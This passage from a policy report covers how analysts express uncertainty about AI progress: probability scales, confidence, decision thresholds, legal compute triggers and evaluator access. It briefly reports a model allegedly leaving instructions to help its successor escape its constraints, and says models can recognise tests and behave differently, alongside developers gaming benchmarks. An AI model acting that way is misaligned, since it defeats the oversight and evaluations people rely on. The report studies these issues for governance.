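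The UK government, in its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, asks analysts to separate judgements that use available information from those that rest entirely on assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each main finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) includes in this account the quality of the evidence, how far it agrees, and how the authors combined it.

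### Three meanings of "likely"

*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all intelligence organisations adopted fixed lists of probability words after the Iraq failure. Each word stands for a range of probabilities, but the ranges differ between organisations. The table compares the scales from ICD 203, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the IPCC. Where the terms differ, it gives each organisation's own.

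| Level | US (ICD 203) | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very low | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Low | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Middle | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
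| High | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very high | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Highest | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

American and British analysts call a 60% chance "likely", but IPCC authors call it "about as likely as not". A 40% chance is "unlikely" in the United States, a "realistic possibility" in Britain and "about as likely as not" at the IPCC. If all three used these terms to tell a minister that an AI-assisted attack had a 40% chance of happening, the minister could easily think that they disagreed.

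The IPCC's probability ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for a chance of exactly 50%. An international report on AI should therefore print the number beside the word every time.

### How readers interpret the words

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% would together span 19 percentage points and share 10 of them, an overlap of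 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word with a link to the official table | 39% |
| The word with a pop-up showing the range | 40% |
| The word with the range in brackets | 66% |

Only about half of the readers who had the link or the pop-up used it. A glossary at the back of a report is therefore a poor substitute for numbers in the text. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* argues that this way of scoring was too harsh, because it penalised readers who gave a narrow range within the official range. A more lenient measure raised the scores, but numbers in brackets still worked best.

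People also misread the IPCC's probability terms. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested them in 24 countries. Fordham University reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, when the IPCC means at least 90%. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Budescu (2016) proposed letting IPCC authors print a narrower range than the official one where their data allowed it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

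Negative words for low probabilities, such as "unlikely", can also suggest that scientists disagree, which matters when describing catastrophic risks. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, readers took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean about 20%, but 48% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In another, readers inferred more agreement among scientists from a range of 10–33% than from "unlikely". An analyst who thinks that a disaster has a 5% chance should write "a 5% chance", since "very unlikely" may sound like a dismissal of the idea.

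Many analysts still prefer to express uncertainty in words. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts found numbers hard to calculate and worried that they would mislead. In an experiment described by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, but it later dropped the scheme. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success with numbers between 2004 and 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, its members resisted them at first but grew used to them, and paid more attention to the judgements they were making.

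### Separating probability from confidence

A probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence describes how good the grounds for that probability are. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more research will not change that. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that an unreleased model can write a working cyberattack, but move to 90% or 10% after a day of testing it. The analyst's initial 50% therefore deserves much less confidence than the 50% for the coin.

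The three organisations handle confidence differently. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low according to their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. IPCC authors choose from five levels, based on the strength of the evidence and how far it agrees. They may leave out the level when they give a probability they are highly confident in.

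Confidence levels have worked badly in American intelligence analysis. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024 under freedom of information rules, found that agencies used different criteria, that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and that repeated new guidance had not ended the confusion. The paper also questions whether anyone can fully separate confidence from probability, because poor evidence should affect both. It says it is nonsensical to judge, with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. The IPCC has had difficulties too. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the panel's terms inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

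Confidence levels are still worth giving if the analyst adds a reason and says how far the probability could move. An official who reads only "moderate confidence" learns very little. The analyst could instead write, "Moderate confidence, because nobody has tested tasks this long; a test next summer could move the estimate to 35% or 90%." The official can then see what evidence is missing and decide whether to wait for it.

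### Techniques for exposing the reasoning

In a key-assumptions check, the analyst lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold, then asks what would happen if each were false. An assumption that would overturn the conclusion is a linchpin, and belongs in the main text. For a forecast of mass unemployment based on METR's chart, the linchpin is that success on self-contained software tasks carries over to whole jobs. The American and British standards both recommend stating such assumptions, but neither cites evidence that doing so makes forecasts more accurate. The better argument for the check is that it shows critics which assumptions to challenge.

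Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer developed at the CIA, requires more work. The analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method draws attention to evidence that fits every hypothesis and so cannot help choose between them.

Counting the marks against each hypothesis can give the wrong answer. Suppose three items each count slightly against one hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and one item counts strongly against its rival, with a ratio of 0.1. The first hypothesis has more marks against it, but its odds fall only to about half their earlier value (0.8³ = 0.51), while the rival's odds fall to a tenth.

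The method also failed to improve accuracy in a trial. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no particular method, and the trained group was slightly less accurate. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. The trial used only one artificial task, and the method may still help a reader follow an argument, but an official should not treat a completed grid as evidence that the conclusion is right.

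A sensitivity table shows how much the answer depends on each assumption. The table below gives the number of months until agents can do a working month (167 hours) of work. It combines three starting points with three doubling times: METR's fitted rate, the rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the November record, and the old seven-month trend.

| Measure | Current length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
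|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 5.4 hours | 18 | 22 | 35 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, no human help, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 22 | 27 | 44 |

At the fast rate, moving from METR's tasks to OpenAI's adds 13 months to the estimate. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months adds only 9 months in the first row. The official should therefore decide which kind of work matters before asking how fast AI is improving.

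Published models let readers check longer arguments in the same way. The AI Futures Project has put its forecasting model online, so readers can change its assumptions and see how the forecast dates change. Someone who thinks research will soon run short of computing power can test whether that delays full automation by months or decades. Two people who get different dates can compare their settings to find which assumption causes the difference.

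However, readers can change only the settings that the modellers made adjustable, and no setting will reveal a bottleneck that the equations leave out. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of structural uncertainty, which comes from omitting or misunderstanding part of how a system works. METR reports that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures model. If the two models agreed, that would offer some reassurance that the extra detail in the full model does not drive the result, but it would be weak evidence that the structure they share is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the forecasters challenge the main assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with events.

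Recording disagreement helps protect against false consensus. For the malware study by Murray and colleagues, a brief would have been more useful if it gave the two groups' answers, around 38% and 70%, and the reason for each, rather than the average of 58%. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. ODNI also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

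An analyst should put the strongest disagreement beside the main judgement, where readers are less likely to ignore it, and say what the official would do differently if the dissenters were correct. Dissenters can be right, as the State Department's intelligence bureau was when it disagreed with the 2002 US intelligence estimate about Iraq's nuclear programme.

### Using evidence that readers cannot see

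Some AI evidence has to stay private. Manheim notes that auditors may need to keep a test secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. Companies also need to protect trade secrets, and governments need to protect intelligence sources. An analyst who uses private evidence in a brief should state what they saw, what was missing, who withheld it and why, and how far the conclusion depends on it. METR met much of this standard in its November report on Anthropic by disclosing that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

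The analyst can show this dependence by giving two probabilities. Suppose the public evidence supports a 40% chance that a company's models have passed some threshold, and private evidence raises this to 60%. The odds have gone from 2:3 to 3:2, so the private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. An official who started at 20% can apply the same ratio and reach 36%. If the official suspects that the company showed the analyst only favourable material and cuts the ratio to 1.5, the result is 27%. With the 60% alone, the official could only accept or reject the analyst's conclusion.

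The analyst should also say who chose the material. The same evidence is stronger if an evaluator picked it from a company's full records than if the company selected it. ODNI's list of things to report about a source includes access, motives and possible bias, all of which apply to a developer describing its own models.

### A brief on "a month's work"

Suppose a minister has heard that AI agents will soon do a month's work and asks for a short brief. A bad one might read:

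> AI agents will soon be able to do a month's work. The length of task they can handle is doubling every few months, and experts have high confidence that they could likely replace many knowledge workers in the near future. Some sceptics disagree, but AI has repeatedly exceeded expectations. The department should prepare urgently.

Most of these phrases could pass an internal review because they are too vague to be proved wrong, whatever happens by 2029. "Soon" and "the near future" have no dates. "Handle" could mean succeeding half the time or nearly always, and "work" could mean software tests or a whole job. The second sentence goes from task lengths to replacing workers but leaves out the assumption that connects them. It also mixes "high confidence" with "could likely", so the minister cannot tell how probable the event is or how good the evidence is. The brief also omits who the experts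 are and why the sceptics disagree.

The next table gives a better brief in the left column and comments on it in the right. The probabilities in the brief are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Brief | Comment |
|---|---|
| It is likely (about 70%) that by the end of June 2028 a public AI agent will succeed half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a working month (167 hours). | The main message comes first, with an event, a success rate, a date and a number. A 70% chance is "likely" on all three official scales. |
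| In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the current length at 27 hours. It used new tasks, so the figure is not fully comparable with earlier ones. | This gives the observation and the main limit of the measurement. |
| If the length doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it will reach a working month in 9 to 18 months. This assumes that growth does not slow and that month-long tasks pose no new kind of difficulty. If either assumption is wrong, the date will be later. | Even the slower rate meets the June 2028 deadline. The remaining 30% allows for a slowdown or an error in the starting figure. |
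| Confidence in this estimate is moderate. Several years of results support the trend, but nobody has measured how agents perform on tasks this long. | Confidence has its own sentence and a reason. |
| Such agents would probably affect cybersecurity first, because attackers can try again after a failure. The forecast is only weak evidence of job losses. | This is the risk judgement. It leaves the choice of policy to the minister. |
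| The strongest rival reading is that tests overstate what agents can do in practice. Agents working alone at OpenAI in October succeeded half the time at tasks of about two hours. From there, a month is roughly two to four years away, so the chance of reaching it by June 2028 is about 10%. OpenAI's records are private, but the 70% does not depend on them. | The rival gets its own evidence and probability. The last sentence tells the minister which conclusion would suffer if OpenAI's figures were wrong. |
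| If METR's figure is above 100 hours in June 2027, the 70% should rise to about 90%. If it is below 50 hours, it should fall to about 35%. If nobody has measured it, the question stays open. | The minister can check the forecast a year before its deadline. |

A reader can check the 70% against these planned revisions, which should average to today's estimate when weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the author sees a 35% chance of a figure above 100 hours, a 20% chance of one below 50, and a 45% chance of one in between, which would leave the estimate at 70%. The average is 0.35 × 90 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.45 × 70 = 70. If it were 80, the author would already have reason to raise the estimate.

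### When an official wants one number

Busy officials may want a single number instead of seven rows, and some research supports them. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Tran and colleagues found that people calculated more accurately with exact probabilities than with words, but that ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 were no better than words. Participants in focus groups for *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, generally found concise statements easier to understand. Broniatowski argues that decision makers mainly need the bottom-line meaning in context.

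Readers may also overlook the uncertainty that a range is meant to show. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports an experiment in which readers considered a present-day statistic no more uncertain when it came with a numerical range than when it came with no warning. They noticed the uncertainty when the message described it in words. An analyst who wants the minister to remember that METR's figure is uncertain should say so in a sentence as well as printing the interval.

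The analyst can therefore lead with one number, provided that it answers the official's question. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of damage if a certain event happened. It is worth buying if the chance of the event is above 25%. The analyst estimates a 70% chance that agents will be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time, and a 10% chance that they will do a month of ordinary work unsupervised. The official should buy the precaution if the first development would cause the damage, but not if only the second would. An official who had asked for one number on "AI agents doing a month's work" could have received either estimate.

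## Tying decisions to indicators and choosing who interprets them

Officials can often act without knowing which of two estimates is right, because most decisions depend only on whether a probability is above a threshold. That threshold depends on the cost of acting and the size of the potential loss, and officials can usually work it out before experts agree on the probability.

### When a disagreement matters

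Suppose a measure costs C and fully prevents a loss L, which has probability p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the measure pays when:

p > C / L

If a $5 million measure would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above a threshold of 5%. One analyst puts the probability at 10%, an expected loss of $10 million, and another puts it at 60%, an expected loss of $60 million. Their estimates differ sixfold, but both justify buying the measure. If the measure costs $30 million, the threshold rises to 30% and only the second estimate justifies buying it.

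The same arithmetic shows how much it is worth paying for a study that would reveal which analyst is right. An official who trusts both analysts equally has an average estimate of 35%, so buys the $30 million measure. With the study, the official would spend $30 million if one analyst is right and accept an expected loss of $10 million if the other is. That averages $20 million, so the study is worth up to $10 million. For the $5 million measure, the study is worth nothing, because the official would buy the measure whatever the result.

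Most measures prevent only a fraction e of the expected loss, which raises the threshold to C / (e × L). A $5 million measure that prevents half of the loss has a threshold of 10%, which leaves the first analyst indifferent. If it prevents a quarter, the threshold is 20% and the analysts disagree about buying it. People who agree on the probability can also disagree on the action. In the earlier example of DNA screening, both panels put the overall risk of a biological attack at 10% while the government's decision was still open. The first panel expected screening to cut the risk from 16% to 4%, and the second from 10.5% to 9.5%. If an attack would cause a $100 million loss, screening is worth $12 million by the first panel's estimates and $1 million by the second's.

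Measures that officials cannot undo need a stronger case. Suppose the $30 million measure is permanent, and waiting a year will show which analyst is right about the risk in later years. Waiting adds a 4% chance of the loss, which costs $4 million on average. Adding the average cost of $20 million after that year brings the total to $24 million, so waiting is better than spending $30 million now, even though the probability is above the threshold. If the government could cancel the measure after a year and recover 80% of its money, acting now would cost $23 million on average and would be slightly better.

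Waiting to act can also have irreversible effects, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a government can end a three-month delay to a model's release.

The rule is least helpful for the worst outcomes. If L is the loss of most of humanity, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this argument to defend every additional safety measure. They list drawbacks that planners easily overlook because they are spread out or delayed, such as rules that favour large companies over startups, or limits that weaken defensive uses of AI. A badly designed measure could therefore increase the catastrophic risk it was meant to reduce. When L is huge, officials will learn more by comparing how much risk different measures remove for the same money than by comparing any one measure with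 doing nothing.

### Matching policies to evidence

RAND generally advises tying security measures to what models can do and labour policy to economic effects. Its reasoning also covers policies that should not wait for either kind of evidence.

| Policy | Evidence that should set its timing | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities, assuming the earlier of the plausible dates | Testers need access before release, and a new ability may not change the balance between attackers and defenders |
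| Research, infrastructure and training of specialists | None: support should be continuous | Stopping and restarting is expensive, because these investments take years to mature |
| Help for displaced workers | Job losses, wages and productivity | Governments need years to build the programmes, and job losses could be sudden |
| Testing and monitoring capacity | None: it is useful on any timeline | Under the shortest timelines it may not be ready in time |

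Support for displaced workers could be split into two steps. A labour ministry can design a larger unemployment scheme and get the necessary law passed now, then start payments when job losses reach a stated level. If it waits for job losses before preparing the scheme, help could arrive years late.

METR's March 2025 proposal to the White House made a similar division. It suggested that the government prepare to require reporting and outside oversight above some scale of training or deployment, and stronger security above some level of capability. Scale is easier to observe than capability but is a weaker indicator of danger, so it is a reasonable basis for a light requirement such as reporting but a poor one for a burdensome requirement.

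### Designing a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, a level, an action and a reviewer. The level, which officials tend to argue about most, depends on how long the action takes.

Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for AI agents that can complete a working month (167 hours) of software work half the time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold during those 12 months, so the trigger for starting preparation should be about 17 hours. If they double every seven months, the trigger should be about 51 hours. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so preparation should already have begun under the faster rate, but not yet under the slower one. If the government waited until time horizons reached 167 hours, it would start a year late at either rate.

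A low trigger level reduces the risk of a late alarm but produces more false ones. Watching many indicators has the same effect. If a ministry tracks ten indicators with independent errors, and each has a 5% chance per quarter of crossing its level by mistake, the ministry has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two indicators to cross in the same quarter cuts this to about 30%, but delays a true alarm if the second indicator is slow.

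The number of false alarms a government can tolerate depends on the cost of the action they trigger. If a $100 million loss has a 1% probability, a $100,000 review with a one-in-ten chance of averting it would break even. A $30 million ban would not be worth its cost at that probability. Governments can therefore set a low trigger for a review and a higher one for more expensive actions.

Gaming is harder to allow for because it can make an indicator look either reassuring or alarming, depending on what the company wants. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. A company facing a safety trigger has the opposite incentive, to submit a weaker version or stop publishing the figure. The reviewer should be able to choose which model to test and should have no stake in the result. OpenAI funded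 the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is a milder example, since the company judged for itself whether it had reached the threshold, and METR later found it plausible that the July models already had.

### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revisit their longer timelines when AI can autonomously complete multiweek software projects, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are good indicators because they concern the speed of future progress, but neither is precise enough yet for a planner to know when to act.

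If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks (80 hours), the date depends on the required success rate and on whose tasks are used. The table starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the 80% horizon implied by METR's usual curve, and the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's internal records.

| Meaning of "can complete" | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
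| Half the time on METR's tasks | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 80% of the time on METR's tasks | January 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Half the time on tasks delegated at OpenAI, without help | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |

The research trigger has the same weakness, since Anthropic has already passed one half by one of its own measures but not by another. A planner who waits for the data before choosing a definition will probably pick the one that suits the existing plan.

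RAND also cautions against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues infer from this that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance when they are reached. The same history could also be an argument for trip wires, because officials who haven't committed to act in advance will keep finding reasons to wait.

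A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the policy to judgement. When the trigger is met, a named official would have to publish a decision by a deadline, even if it is to do nothing. Automatic action makes sense only where delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, as with a short hold on a model's release while testers examine it.

### Thresholds written into law

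Some triggers are already law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

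Legislators set each number in advance as a judgement about risk. The compute figure is a proxy for capability, and the revenue figure is a proxy for a company's ability to afford compliance. Neither measures danger, as three familiar models show.

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
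| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

A compute threshold alone would have missed DeepSeek-V3, the basis for a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1.

Better algorithms make such cases more common. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year. The same drop would take 40 months at the low end of his range (2× a year) and about seven months at the high end (50× a year). The compute needed to train a model with a given level of dangerous ability will therefore eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

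Cheaper chips, by contrast, could let many more developers cross a compute threshold, including some far behind the frontier. At DeepSeek's reported costs, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, those figures will fall to about $2.3 million and $23 million in five years.

Legislators who want to update a compute threshold have to decide what it is for, because a single number cannot track both a fixed level of dangerous ability and the most advanced models. If they are worried about biological weapons, the threshold should come down, since the dangerous level of ability stays roughly the same while the compute needed to reach it falls. If they are worried about the unknown abilities of the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the compute used to train those models grows.

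The EU law allows for more correction than the American ones. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

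### Official interpreters

Someone has to decide whether a model below the threshold is dangerous, and whether a crossed trigger means what it seems to. Governments have created several bodies to help make these decisions. The ratings below are judgements based on how each body works.

| Body | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Weak: mostly published research | Strong: the writers control the text | A report each year, with shorter updates | Broad scientific standing, no powers |
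| UN scientific panel | Weak: it synthesises existing research | Fairly strong: members serve in a personal capacity, but governments appoint them | One report a year | Backing of the UN General Assembly, no powers |
| EU scientific panel | Potentially strong, through the Commission | Strong on paper: members must be independent of AI developers | Potentially fast, but the Commission decides what follows | Strongest: its alerts can lead to legal measures |
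| UK AI Security Institute | Strong while companies cooperate | Moderate: part of a government department | Days to weeks | Technical standing, no power to block a model |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Strong while companies cooperate | Moderate: part of the Department of Commerce | Days to weeks | Technical standing, no power to block a model |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contribute. Countries nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the text says, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. When the experts disagree, the report describes their positions instead of trying to average them. The 2025 edition, for example, reported that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely,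 and others think it is fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

That approach avoids the false consensus that averaging can create, but it gives an official little to act on, because the passage omits how many experts are in each group and what evidence would change their minds. Adding each group's probability estimate and main crux would make the report much more useful for applying the cost-loss rule, without requiring anyone to agree.

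The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three-year terms. Under its founding resolution, the panel is to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and to present the first at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can give countries without their own testers a common account of the evidence, but it is a poor source on shifts in military power because the resolution limits it to non-military matters.

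The EU panel is the only one of the five that can formally start an enforcement process. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Commission can decline to act on an alert or a request, so the panel's power depends on how willing the Commission is to confront a large company.

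The British and American institutes are better at measurement because they test models themselves, sometimes before release. But a company that dislikes their findings can decline to cooperate next time. Officials would do well to use the institutes for capability findings and the international reports for the range of interpretations. Pal similarly argues in *No good AI governance without good measurement* that partnerships let institutions govern a field that moves too fast for any of them to govern alone.

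### Who gets to see the evidence

Private evaluators have recently had deeper access than most public bodies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

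The terms on which companies give evaluators access affect what readers can conclude from the reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it did not redact anything. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three. Readers will see one unfavourable review in eight and conclude that problems are less than half as common as they are. Under the terms of its November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

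METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a personal case for publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict, as well as the verdict itself. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

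Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. This is a good reason to want evidence before audits. But the November assessment, six weeks later, shows how far trade secrets can limit the proposal. The most informative evidence about faster research was also the evidence Anthropic most wanted to keep from competitors.

Legislators have therefore started to ask for information themselves. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked OpenAI in August whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to make that happen. Senators separately demanded information after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents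 and the company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee about the incident (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

In Britain, the chair of the Commons business and science committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment, and the company declined. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that a reason not to publish material is not a reason to avoid sharing it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

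Byrne's distinction also answers the main objection to a congressional subpoena, that it would help competitors, but only if the committee can keep the information secret. Even specialist evaluators are targets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Legislators would also need help interpreting the evidence they received. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. A subpoena could show whether the company had hidden something obvious, but it would not settle how much of the speed-up AI had caused. A committee with no technical staff might adopt the interpretation it preferred.

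Some proposals would make access permanent. The advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* proposes that Congress require outside assessment like METR's pilot. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a dedicated committee to address automated AI research. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a halt to advanced AI development.

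Examiners are the more promising way to improve interpretation, because they could follow a company's records over time and choose what to look at. But they might adopt the company's view, so Congress would need to rotate them and have others check their work. The cost-loss rule favours examiners over a halt when probabilities are in dispute. Examiners cost little compared with the losses at stake, so people with very different estimates can support them, whereas those people would disagree about a halt because it is much more expensive.

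### Oversight by inquiry

Better access will not help if the measurements stop working. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that this is bound to happen. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that people who know how they are assessed will aim for the measure and neglect what it stands for. Volkswagen did this deliberately when it wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran during them. AI models can do something similar without being told to, since some can recognise a test.

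When a benchmark stops being useful, the usual response is to replace it with a harder one. Gasser and colleagues want regulators to also ask why it stopped being useful and what that reveals about the developers and the rules. They propose using several measures that constrain one another instead of one overall score, giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, and creating bodies whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. Those bodies would watch for warning signs such as sudden saturation, top models with nearly identical scores, and benchmark gains that do not appear in practice.

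The last sign is already visible in the widening gap between METR's time horizons and the horizons implied by OpenAI's delegated tasks. Before using time horizons in another trigger, an official following this approach would ask whether they still indicate what agents can do at work.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, so the essay overstates its case when it claims that models adapt to an evaluation while taking it. Instead, developers adjust the next version, or the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Secret questions help with the first problem, but the second requires monitoring in ordinary use. Epoch AI has also found that capability scores on unrelated subjects tend to rise together, so an overall capability score is less misleading than the essay suggests when it says that gains in one area do not reliably predict gains in another. That objection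 is much stronger for safety, because a more capable model may be no more honest.

The Volkswagen and Hubble cases can also support more measurement. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and regulators could act because the law set a numerical limit. The Hubble telescope's flawed mirror passed its checks because the testing instrument was faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. In both cases the remedy was a second measurement. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) accordingly calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

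Inquiry has drawbacks too. A company can plan for a fixed number and a court can enforce it, whereas an open-ended review gives officials more discretion and lobbyists more opportunity to influence the result. Reviews are also slow, and capabilities may double several times before one is finished. Expiry dates could leave a gap in the rules if legislators failed to agree on a replacement, which would reward anyone able to block the vote.

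These objections are reasons to keep numerical triggers and build the inquiry around them. For example, a labour ministry might promise an employment assessment once a model passes 60% on the Remote Labor Index. It could also have people who neither run the index nor build models check each year whether high scores still go with useful work. The trigger would expire at the end of 2028 unless that check supported it. If it expired with no replacement, the ministry would have to carry out the assessment anyway, so nobody could avoid scrutiny by letting the index become unreliable.
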